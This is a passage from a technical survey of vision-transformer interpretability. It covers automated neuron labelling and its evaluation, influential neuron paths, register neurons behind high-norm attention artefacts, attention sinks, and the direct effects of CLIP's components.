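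A claim about the prediction for a single image needs a test on that image. One can remove the highlighted patches from the sequence and compare the drop in confidence with the drop from removing the same number of random patches. If removing the highlighted patches causes a much larger drop, that is good evidence that the prediction depended on the region. If the model also gives the same answer from the highlighted patches alone, the region is sufficient for the prediction.

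Even this shows a doctor only that the model used the area around the lesion. The model could have responded to the lesion's shape, to the texture of the surrounding tissue, or to information that attention had brought there from elsewhere in the scan. Telling these apart requires examining what the model computes at those patches.

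## What an explanation of a single neuron says

Researchers study the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers to find out what the model computes at a patch. There are too many neurons to examine by hand, so most methods produce explanations automatically. An explanation describes what makes a neuron active, and can be a set of photographs, a synthetic image or a few words.

### How researchers explain a neuron

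The simplest way to explain a neuron is to run the model on a large image collection and look at the images that activate the neuron most. The researcher then has to guess what those images have in common. If they all show lizards on gravel, the neuron could be responding to the lizards or to the gravel.

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures which concept best matches a neuron's activity, rather than guessing. It uses images in which people have labelled the pixels with concepts such as "grass". For each concept, it takes the area where the neuron is highly active and the concept is present, and divides it by the area where either is true. The concept with the highest ratio becomes the neuron's label. The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled.

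CLIP can supply the labels instead. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP to compute how similar each image is to each concept in a list. It then records the neuron's average activation on each image and picks the concept whose similarities best match those activations. The list can contain any words, but the method can only choose labels from that list.

MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes its own descriptions. It represents a neuron by 15 images, with the most active regions marked. People described such regions for about 20,000 units, including 1,200 feed-forward neurons of a DINO vision transformer. From these descriptions, two networks learned to estimate how likely a person is to write description d for a set of regions E, and how likely for any neuron at all. MILAN searches for a description with a high value of

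$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The second term penalizes phrases that would fit almost any neuron. When MILAN's networks were trained only on convolutional models, its descriptions of ViT neurons scored 0.34 for agreement with human descriptions, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Transfers between two convolutional networks scored 0.28 and 0.35, so the change of architecture did little harm. *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's dependence on its own annotated dataset limits its use on other tasks.

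Other systems run experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) argues that earlier methods are useful for little beyond generating hypotheses. Its agent, MAIA, is a language model that can look at the images that most activate a neuron, then test a guess by generating new images or editing existing ones. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA described neurons better than baseline methods in several models, including DINO.

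*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose another concept, for ten rounds in all. For one neuron, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the final labels were not in the initial list of concepts.

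### Different things called "neuron"

A neuron here is a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, measured after the non-linearity. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* uses the word in the same way, but many papers don't. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to an element of a layer's parameters. The ViT "neurons" in LINE are the coordinates of the encoder's final output, so they belong to the residual stream. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests another labelling method on channels of convolutional networks and sparse features of CLIP, so its results don't apply directly to feed-forward neurons.

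The difference matters most in Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, who call coordinate j of patch i's vector a neuron. To draw it at the input, they multiply the patch's pixels by the j-th filter of the matrix that turns patches into tokens. From the second layer on, they average the pictures from the layer before, using the attention weights:

$$V(z_{l+1}^{i,j}) = \sum_k a_l^{k,i}\, V(z_l^{k,j})$$

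Here a is the attention weight between patches k and i. The formula contains no value vectors and no feed-forward layer. It also computes coordinate j only from coordinate j of the previous layer, whereas a real attention head mixes all the coordinates. The resulting picture is closer to attention rollout applied to a filtered image than to an explanation of a feed-forward unit. For example, Nguyen and colleagues find that neurons at background patches contain information about the object. In these pictures, that finding follows from how the attention weights are distributed across patches.

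### Synthesised images for neurons, queries and keys

Ghiasi and colleagues made synthetic images for many kinds of unit in ViT-B/16. They started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise one unit's activation, summed over all patches:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_k \Big[\sum_p f_p(t_k(x)) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(t_k(x))\Big]$$

Here f_p is the unit's activation at patch p, and t_k shifts the image slightly, changes its colours and adds noise, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel values. TV measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and penalising it discourages speckled images.

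This produced readable images for the 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each layer, with edges and textures in early layers and whole objects in late ones. In CLIP, some neurons seemed to respond to broader ideas. The synthetic image for one of them resembled a disco ball, and the photographs that activated it most showed speakers, a record player and a performer.

The same procedure failed on the 768-dimensional queries, keys and values. The images were mostly high-frequency patterns, and those for deep layers looked much like those for early layers. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the model has to fit so much information into 768 numbers that each number helps represent many concepts. The feed-forward layer has four times as many numbers and can keep concepts more separate. Their images for the inputs of attention layers fit this hypothesis. These were roughly readable in early layers, where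 there are fewer features to represent, and became jumbled in later ones.

The choice of coordinates may matter as much as their number. If one rotates all the queries and keys of a head by the same matrix R, every attention score stays the same:

$$(Rq_i)\cdot(Rk_j) = q_i \cdot k_j$$

As in the residual stream, little in training therefore favors giving a single coordinate its own meaning, however many coordinates there are. The GELU rules out such rotations for neurons. The feed-forward layer thus differs from the others both in its number of coordinates and in whether they can be rotated, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

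Readable images for every query and key coordinate would still not explain an attention weight, because the score behind each weight is the sum of 64 products, one for each coordinate of the head. The synthesis also produces images that activate one unit at as many patches as possible, while an attention score depends on a pair of tokens. The paired directions that Pan and colleagues extracted from the query and key matrices are better suited to explaining attention weights.

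### A neuron's map beside an attention map

A neuron has an activation at every patch, and one can lay these activations out over the image. The result looks much like an attention map, and Ghiasi and colleagues even describe it as highlighting the regions that a feature "attends to", although the neuron itself does not perform attention.

The map of the layer-5 gravel neuron, for example, covers the rocky ground but not the lizard on it, so it shows where the neuron's pattern is present. An attention map of the same photograph would show where one head draws information from, and it could be bright on the lizard, the gravel or both, regardless of this neuron's activity.

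| | Neuron's activation map | Attention map |
|---|---|---|
| Value at a patch | How strongly the neuron responds to that patch's token | Share of a head's weight that the reading token gives to the patch |
| Competition between patches | None | The weights over all tokens sum to 1 |
| Where the output goes | Back to the same patch's token | To the reading token |

Suppose the neuron has an activation of 3 at every gravel patch, and an attention head divides all its weight evenly among those patches. Each patch gets a weight of 0.01 if gravel covers 100 patches, and 0.5 if it covers only two. The attention map is therefore 50 times brighter at each gravel patch in the second case, even though the patch's contents and the neuron's activation are the same.

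Neuron maps also depend on earlier attention. A layer-6 neuron in the same model responded to the grass and snow behind a wolf but not to the wolf. In the last layer, a neuron for shopping carts was active fairly evenly across the image. By then attention has spread information about the image to all tokens, so this neuron's map doesn't show where the cart is.

### What a label leaves out

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the aim of most neuron explanations as a readable approximation of the function from the input to the neuron's activation. The label "gravel" is then a claim that the neuron is active when the image contains gravel and inactive otherwise. Researchers can test this claim by showing the model images with and without gravel.

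The label "gravel" describes what activates the neuron, not what the neuron causes, since a neuron's output vector need not match its input pattern. The label would be correct whether the neuron raises the score for "lizard", lowers the score for "goldfish" or changes where a later head attends. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), which is about language models, therefore describes both what activates a unit and what its activation leads to. For CLIP, there are also text descriptions of neurons based on their effects through later attention heads.

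A correct label also doesn't describe how the information reached the neuron. The paper that introduced MILAN gives the example of a unit in a convolutional network that is active on grass near animals, but not on grass alone. A feed-forward neuron in a ViT could behave the same way. But it receives only the token of the grass patch, so some earlier attention head must have moved information about the animal into that token. The label "grass near animals" would be correct, but it wouldn't identify that head or the patch the information came from.

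### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* shows a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description of it left out the cupcakes. If a later attention head gives more weight to patches where this neuron is active, someone relying on the description could not explain why the head attends to a cupcake.

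It isn't always clear whether the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. Disco balls and record players look different, but both are associated with music. A person who sees only the images could call the neuron polysemantic or say that it represents one abstract concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic neuron as one that is active if concept A or concept B is present, so a label that names only A is too specific. Methods that search for a single best concept are prone to this error. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may explore only one of a neuron's concepts, because each round builds on the concepts that scored highest in earlier rounds. An alternative is to learn sparse features and explain those instead of neurons.

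### Testing whether labels are right

In the usual test, people look at a neuron's top images and judge whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues use a neuron that is active on pets to show why this is inadequate. Their six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap |
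|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether a label fits the top images measures only the first of these columns, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Checking only whether images that fit the label activate the neuron gives "dog" and "pet" the same score. The overlap, which Network Dissection also uses, is highest for the right label, "pet".

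They turned this into two checks for any measure of label quality. Starting from a correct label, they unmarked the concept in a random half of the images that had it, or marked it in random images until twice as many were marked. A sound measure should give a lower score both times. Five of 18 measures passed, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation between activation and concept. Most of the others failed because concepts are rare. If only one image in a thousand contains the concept, a measure that depends mostly on the other 999 hardly changes.

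Tests with generated images fail the check with missing concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, generates images for every candidate label and measures the neuron's average response a(t) to each label t:

$$\phi(t) = \frac{a(t) - \min_s a(s)}{\max_s a(s) - \min_s a(s)}$$

A label scores 1 if its images activate the neuron more than the images for any other candidate label. The images contain only the concept in the prompt, so the test can miss a second concept that activates the neuron almost as much.

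In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used paid raters to measure the correlation across all kinds of images. Having three people check a single label on the whole ImageNet validation set would have cost about $600. The researchers cut this to $0.72 by using two raters and 90 images, mostly ones they expected to matter to the result, and corrected the estimate for this selection. They tested 100 neurons from the last feed-forward layer of a ViT-B/16, using the activations at the class token.

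The table gives average correlations. The automated test used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to judge whether each image contained the concept. The last column combines the raters' answers with SigLIP's outputs.

| Method | Automated test | Raters | Raters and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
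| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| Network Dissection | 0.034 | not tested | not tested |
| MILAN | 0.019 | not tested | not tested |

Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, though here it could use only one concept. INVERT chooses among class labels, and Describe-and-Dissect has a language model write the description.

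All the correlations are low. Even at 0.238, the label accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the neuron's activation. This is partly because raters made mistakes on about 13% of images and because a yes-or-no label can't reflect how strongly the neuron activates. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to find its labels, which gives it an advantage in two of the columns. With the raters alone, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

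The two lowest scores are partly an artefact. Network Dissection and MILAN need a map of activations over the image, but a neuron has only one value at the class token, so the test gave them a map with the same value everywhere. Network Dissection's list of concepts also lacks the animal species that late neurons in ImageNet models respond to.

When Oikarinen and colleagues let Linear Explanations describe each neuron with several concepts, it used an average of 1.8 per ViT neuron, and its automated score rose from 0.297 to 0.349. Polysemanticity therefore explains some of the poor fit, but most of the poor fit remained even with the additional concepts.

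The results for LINE depend heavily on the measure. For ViT-B/16, an image generated from LINE's label excited the unit more than a control image 94% of the time, compared with 79% for INVERT. But the correlation with activations on real images was only about 0.026 for LINE and 0.023 for INVERT. LINE is good at naming something that strongly excites a unit, but its labels hardly predict how the unit responds to real images. These units are coordinates of the residual stream, so the figures may not hold for feed-forward neurons.

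Editing the image gives more direct evidence about a label. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a generative model to remove a steam train from a photograph while leaving the rest of the scene in place. The activation of the unit labelled "steam train" fell to nearly zero. A successful edit like this rules out the possibility that the unit was responding to the railway track. However, the unit was in a convolutional network, not a vision transformer, and the editing sometimes failed to remove the object or damaged the image.

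### Paths of influential neurons

Labels treat each neuron on its own, although a prediction depends on many neurons in different layers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for a path, which consists of one influential neuron per layer. They score a set of N neurons by

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar w_1, \ldots, \alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

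F is the probability of the correct class, and w̄_n is the activation of the n-th chosen neuron. The integral adds up the gradients as α scales the activations of all the chosen neurons together from zero to their actual values. The search begins in the first layer, tries every neuron, keeps the one with the highest score and moves on to the next layer. This avoids comparing all possible paths, but it may miss the best path.

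The score is not the change in probability that the neurons cause together. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of all the chosen neurons, including the others'. Its average for a ViT-L/32 was 1.01, while no probability can change by more than 1. The interventions are therefore better evidence. Wang and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero or doubled them, and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points:

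| Model | Zeroed: most active neurons | Zeroed: neuron path | Doubled: most active neurons | Doubled: neuron path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 | −2.40 | −0.33 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −3.81 | −0.45 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −5.28 | −0.86 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 | −26.50 | −1.00 | +7.28 |

A path in ViT-B/16 has only 12 of the model's 36,864 neurons, so a loss of 2.4 points is considerable. The most active neuron in each layer mattered far less, so how strongly a neuron responds is a poor measure of its influence. The gains from doubling are less impressive because the method uses the correct class to choose the neurons. Images of the same class often shared neurons in their paths, and similar classes had similar paths.

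Wang and colleagues also conclude that most neurons are redundant. They kept the five neurons per layer that appeared most often in the paths of a class and set all the others to zero, and the model still classified 54.1% of new images from the same classes correctly. But each image was run with the neurons chosen for its own class, so the choice of neurons gave the model information about the correct answer. Keeping the most active neurons instead gave 53.2%, so the path method added little here.

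A path of neurons does not show how information moves between tokens. Attention affects the score, because the gradients pass through the attention layers. But the formula has one value for each neuron and no patch index, even though a neuron runs once at every token. If a path contains a fur neuron in layer 4 and an ear neuron in layer 5, they could be active at the same patch or at opposite ends of the image. If they are active at different patches, an attention head would have to connect them, and the path does not include that head.

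The two neurons may not be connected. Each can affect the output separately through the residual stream, and the score increases with their joint influence on the prediction, whether or not one affects the other. An older method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison does measure such connections, by multiplying the gradients of each neuron with respect to the one before it. Zeroing the neurons selected by this method reduced ViT-B/16's performance by only 0.5 points, so the most strongly connected neurons are not necessarily the most important for the prediction. Showing that information moved from the fur neuron to the ear neuron would require blocking the attention between their patches and checking whether the ear neuron's activation fell.

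## Neurons that create artefacts in attention maps

A few neurons in large vision transformers strongly affect where later attention heads attend. Researchers found them while looking for the cause of bright spots on plain background in many attention maps, and could move the spots by editing the neurons' activations. This is the clearest known case of neurons explaining an attention map.

### Bright spots on plain background

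DINOv2 does well on tasks such as depth estimation, but *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that it does poorly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels and works well with DINO. DINO's attention maps follow the outlines of objects, whereas DINOv2's have isolated bright patches in the background. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a later version of the supervised DeiT, have similar artefacts.

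The patch tokens at these spots had output vectors about ten times as long as those of other patch tokens. Darcet and colleagues studied them in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. They called every token with a length (norm) above 150 a high-norm token, and 2.37% of the patch tokens met this definition. The high-norm tokens stood out from about layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 models had them.

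High-norm tokens mostly appeared at patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, such as parts of an even background. A model loses little by discarding the content of such a patch, because the neighbours contain nearly the same information. Linear probes on single tokens suggested that DINOv2 does discard much of it:

| What the probe had to predict | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
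|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (correct) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (correct) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (correct) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (correct) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens contained less information about their own patch than other tokens did and more about the whole image, although the difference in global information was small on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information.

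### Registers

Darcet and colleagues then gave the model spare tokens, called registers, for this purpose. Each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image and passes through all the layers with the other tokens. The model discards the registers at the end.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" retrained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with four registers each, which added less than 2% to the computation. The registers had high norms in place of the patch tokens, and the attention maps became smoother. A single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. With registers, LOST located an object in 55.4% of the VOC 2007 photographs using DINOv2, up from 35.3%, and in 27.1% using DeiT-III, up from 11.7%. Using OpenCLIP, it fell slightly from 38.8% to 37.1%. For that model, LOST used the value vectors, which had shown no artefacts even without registers.

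Retraining a large model is expensive, however, and its success doesn't reveal how the original model produced the high-norm tokens.

### From the bright spots to a few neurons

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the mechanism inside an already trained model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. They measured the length of the longest patch token after each attention and feed-forward sublayer, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. This length jumped after the feed-forward sublayer of layer 6 (counting from 0), and the class token's largest attention weight on any patch rose just afterwards. This order suggests that the feed-forward sublayer creates the long vectors and that attention then concentrates on them.

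They next compared the activations of that layer's neurons at the longest patch token and at a random ordinary patch. At the longest token, most activations were close to zero, but fewer than ten neurons were very active in image after image. These neurons were active at all the high-norm positions and hardly anywhere else, so their activation maps almost exactly matched the map of token lengths.

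Some neurons in earlier layers had similar maps. To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues give every neuron n in every layer l, up to a chosen limit, the score

$$s_{l,n} = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_{l,n}(I_i,p)$$

Here a is the neuron's activation at position p of image I_i, M is the number of images, and O_i is the set of positions whose output tokens have norms above a threshold. The neurons with the highest scores are the register neurons. For OpenCLIP, the threshold was 75, and the algorithm selected ten neurons from layers 0 to 5, before the high-norm tokens appear. Changing their activations also changed those of the neurons in layer 6.

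The score does not depend on activations at ordinary patches, so a neuron that was highly active everywhere would also score well. Editing the neurons gives better evidence. Jiang and colleagues took each register neuron's highest activation in the image, copied it to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero at all other tokens. The chosen patch then became the high-norm token and drew the class token's attention, while the other patches no longer did. By choosing several patches, they could arrange the high-attention spots in any pattern, including a heart.

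Editing the same number of random neurons in each layer had little effect, even when they were given the high activations of the register neurons. Strong activation is therefore not enough, and what the neuron adds to the residual stream also matters. The output vectors of the examined register neurons had large entries in the same few coordinates, unlike those of random neurons.

The results were similar in DINOv2 ViT-L/14, where the long vectors appeared at layer 17 and fewer than 25 neurons in that layer were consistently very active. Editing 45 neurons moved the spots.

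Moving a spot onto a patch also erases what the patch contained. CLIP sometimes names the word written on an object instead of the object. On about 1,000 photographs with misleading words, this happened 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, the figure fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%). This intervention supports the finding from the probes that high-norm tokens lose their local content.

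### A register without retraining

Jiang and colleagues also move the spots out of the image by adding one token of zeros to the input of a trained model, copying the register neurons' highest activations to this token and setting these neurons to zero everywhere else. This test-time register requires no training. In DINOv2, it removed the artefacts from the attention maps and raised LOST's success rate on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers.

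They also trained linear probes on single tokens of DINOv2 ViT-L/14 to predict the ImageNet class:

| Token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class token | 85.6% |
| Patch at the centre of the image | 73.3% |
| High-norm token | 84.5% |
| Trained register | 83.1% |
| Test-time register | 84.5% |

The test-time register began as a vector of zeros, so most of its information about the image must have come through attention. One round of the method may not be enough for every model. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) applies it to SigLIP2, where the outliers were more severe, and has to repeat it when a second set of outliers appears.

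Switching the register neurons off is much worse than moving their activations. When Jiang and colleagues set them to zero in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 without providing another token, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%, a loss of about a fifth. They then gave every head a fixed extra key k′ and value v′, equal to the average key and value of the test-time register over 1,000 images. Before the output matrix, the head's result for token i becomes

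$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\,v_j \;+\; e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}\,v'}{\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\;+\;e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}}$$

Accuracy returned to 71.3%, with no high-norm tokens in any layer. Since k′ and v′ are the same for every image, the drop in accuracy can't have come from losing image-specific information in the high-norm tokens.

### Why heads attend to high-norm tokens

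An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from many other tokens, regardless of its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that sinks tend to be the first tokens of the text in language models and are often redundant patches in ViTs.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces attention sinks to massive activations, which are individual coordinates of a token's vector that are far larger than all others. The paper finds them in CLIP and DINOv2 but not in the masked autoencoder MAE. In a CLIP ViT-L, setting the two largest to zero at layer 13 lowered accuracy significantly, but replacing them with their average over many images hardly changed it.

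A massive activation affects a token's attention score by changing the token's direction. Its length alone doesn't raise the score, because layer normalisation rescales every token before the head computes its key. Suppose the part of a token that depends on the image has length 10, and neurons add a vector of length 300 in a fixed direction at right angles to it. After the token is rescaled to length 1, the image-dependent part has a length of about 0.03. The token's key is then almost the same in every image, and the model can learn queries that match it. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while those for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive, so the softmax gave these tokens most of the weight.

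This account fits another experiment in the 2024 paper, on DINOv2 models trained with four registers. Replacing all the registers after every layer with their averages over 10,000 images left the largest model's ImageNet accuracy at 87.0% and lowered the smallest model's only from 81.9% to 81.7%. The registers thus work mainly as constants, at least for classification, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model stores global information in them and retrieves it later. The linear probes found such information in high-norm tokens and registers, but that doesn't show the model uses it.

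*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two functions of sinks, which may explain why removing them does so much damage. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, a head adds almost nothing to a token that attends to the sink, much as when BERT's heads attend to separators. If the value vector has an ordinary length, the head adds nearly the same vector to every token. The largest DINOv2 model has both kinds of sink. Those in its early and middle layers often had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers mostly had value vectors of ordinary length.

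Changing a sink's near-zero value vector to exactly zero made little difference to the final patch tokens, but blocking attention to the sink altered them much more, because attention weights must sum to 1. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a sink whose value vector is zero, the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. When the sink is blocked, they share the full weight in the same proportions, so the head's output becomes ten times as large.

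Zeroing the value of the other kind of sink did change the final tokens considerably. Replacing that value with a sink's value from another image did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, so these sinks also contribute mostly a constant. Fesser and colleagues found that in a DINOv2 with registers, the registers had become the main sinks and both kinds of sink were still present. A clean attention map over the patches therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped using sinks.

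### High attention without high norm

Darcet and colleagues used "artefact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (March 2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the original experiments on more models and found that an artefact in an attention map is not always a high-norm token. They compared the class token's attention map in the last layer with a map of the output tokens' norms. The two were nearly identical in the largest DINOv2, the main model in the original analysis. In DINOv2 ViT-L, however, some patches, which they call "high-attention tokens", were very bright in the attention map without having unusually high norms.

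Part of the mismatch may arise because they measured the length of tokens leaving the last layer, while attention in that layer depends on the tokens entering it. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that the longest tokens of DINOv2 ViT-L shrink in the last layer, and so identified these tokens one layer earlier. A patch could therefore have a long vector when the class token attends to it and one of ordinary length afterwards.

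High attention and high norm can occur separately in other settings, though. Fesser and colleagues found that the class token is the main sink in the early layers of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, while patches become the main sinks in deeper layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations and sinks occur together in language models largely because the model normalises tokens before each layer. When they removed this arrangement, the two no longer occurred together.

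The reassessment also corrected the claim about model size. The small models OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S had high-norm tokens, and OpenCLIP-B was at least as badly affected as the larger OpenCLIP-H. DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B had no high-norm tokens. The table shows how well linear probes on single tokens predicted the ImageNet class. The "longest" tokens are the top 2% by norm in each model, so even a model without real outliers has some "longest" tokens.

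| Model | Ordinary patch token | Longest patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

PVT-b2 is a hierarchical transformer that reduces the grid of patches to a coarser one in several steps. Its highest-norm tokens were worse for classification, but a probe could read their position with 100% accuracy. The idea that high-norm tokens hold global rather than local information therefore applies to standard ViTs with real outliers, not to every vision transformer. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but they did not determine where the high-norm tokens come from or test the register neurons.

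The absence of outliers in DINOv2-S also weakens a later comparison of registers and high-norm tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the tokens of DINOv2-S into sparse features (learned directions that are active on few inputs). It reports that registers contain more about objects, and high-norm tokens more about texture and background. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity to the model's original representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the features of high-norm tokens. But the high-norm tokens were selected as the 2.37% with the largest norms, in a model that seems to have no distinct high-norm tokens. Removing the five least active register features also had almost the same effect (47.05%), so the damage hardly depended on what the features represented.

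Even when registers remove the high norms, the patch most similar to the class token often lies in the background. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch whose final token was most similar to the class token and checked whether it lay in the box around the object. The patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images for a supervised ViT and 41.5% for one with registers, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. They argue that ViTs learn early in training to spread information about the object into the background, and that high norms are a later symptom. They measured similarity rather than attention, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that registers clean up attention maps.

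### What a label for a register neuron would miss

Jiang and colleagues argue that register neurons have a role unrelated to any image feature, so one can't discover this role by correlating their activations with image content, as most labelling methods do. The patches that excite a register neuron most would probably show pieces of sky, wall or floor with no common subject, and such a method might label the neuron "plain background". This would be a poor label because most plain patches never become high-norm tokens, so it wouldn't predict where the neuron is active. It would also leave out that the neuron redirects the attention of later heads.

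It would be more useful to describe the neuron's output, for example that the neuron adds a large fixed vector to a token and that later heads then attend to that token. Finding this out required measuring the lengths of token vectors and running an experiment on attention.

Even a correct description of the register neurons would explain only part of how a sink forms. If a register neuron responds specifically to redundant patches, earlier attention heads may have compared those patches with their neighbours. Attention also seems to help determine which candidate tokens become sinks. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports two or three high-norm tokens per image in CLIP ViT-L/14. In layers 9 and 10, tokens with slightly larger norms than the rest had value vectors that pointed against the other candidates. Attention to these tokens would therefore reduce the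 other candidates' norms, and the feed-forward layers amplified the difference. By layers 11 and 12, a few tokens had become the sinks.

The evidence for this competition comes mostly from the directions of the vectors, but Lu and colleagues also tested it by intervention. When they masked the current sinks from layer 9 onwards, the vectors of other patches became long and those patches drew the attention instead, in a roughly fixed order. A list of the neurons active at the original sinks would not show which patch comes next. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only neurons and that attention layers or position embeddings may also contribute to the high-norm tokens.

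The register neurons explain only the artefacts in an attention map. Adding a test-time register to OpenCLIP raised the overlap between the last layer's average attention map and hand-drawn object masks from 34.7% to 40.0%. The rest of the pattern, including why a head attends more to one part of the object than another, depends on queries and keys that these neurons don't account for.

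## How much of the output comes directly from attention heads

Register neurons affect a model's output by changing where later heads attend. A component can also affect the output without acting through later layers, because whatever it adds to the class token's residual stream stays there until the end. This contribution is called its direct effect. In CLIP, one can calculate the direct effect of every layer, head and patch, and most of the total comes from attention heads in the last four layers.

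### Splitting CLIP's image vector into parts

With P as the matrix that projects the class token's final vector into the space CLIP shares with text, Gandelsman and colleagues write the image vector as

$$M(I) = P z^0_{\mathrm{CLS}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,\mathrm{Attention}^{l}_{\mathrm{CLS}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,\mathrm{FeedForward}^{l}_{\mathrm{CLS}}$$

The first term is the same for every image. Each attention term is itself a sum over heads h and source tokens i, so the attention part becomes

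$$\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = A^{(l,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},i}\; P\,W_O W_V\, x_i$$

with x_i the normalised token that enters layer l. A ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, which gives 98,688 of these vectors per image. Summing over positions gives the direct effect of one head, and summing over layers and heads gives that of one position.

However, OpenCLIP normalises the class token once more before applying P, and this step is not linear. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation from the ordinary run and treat them as constants. They fold the scaling into P and divide the remaining shift equally among the terms. The terms then still add up to the image vector, but subtracting one doesn't give exactly the vector the model would produce without it, because removing a term would also change the mean and standard deviation.

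### Removing the direct effects

To find out which parts matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation. They replaced the direct effects of all feed-forward layers at once with their averages over the ImageNet validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy:

| OpenCLIP model | Intact | Loss in percentage points | Feed-forward direct effects averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 3.18 | 67.04% |
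| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 1.13 | 74.12% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 1.65 | 76.30% |

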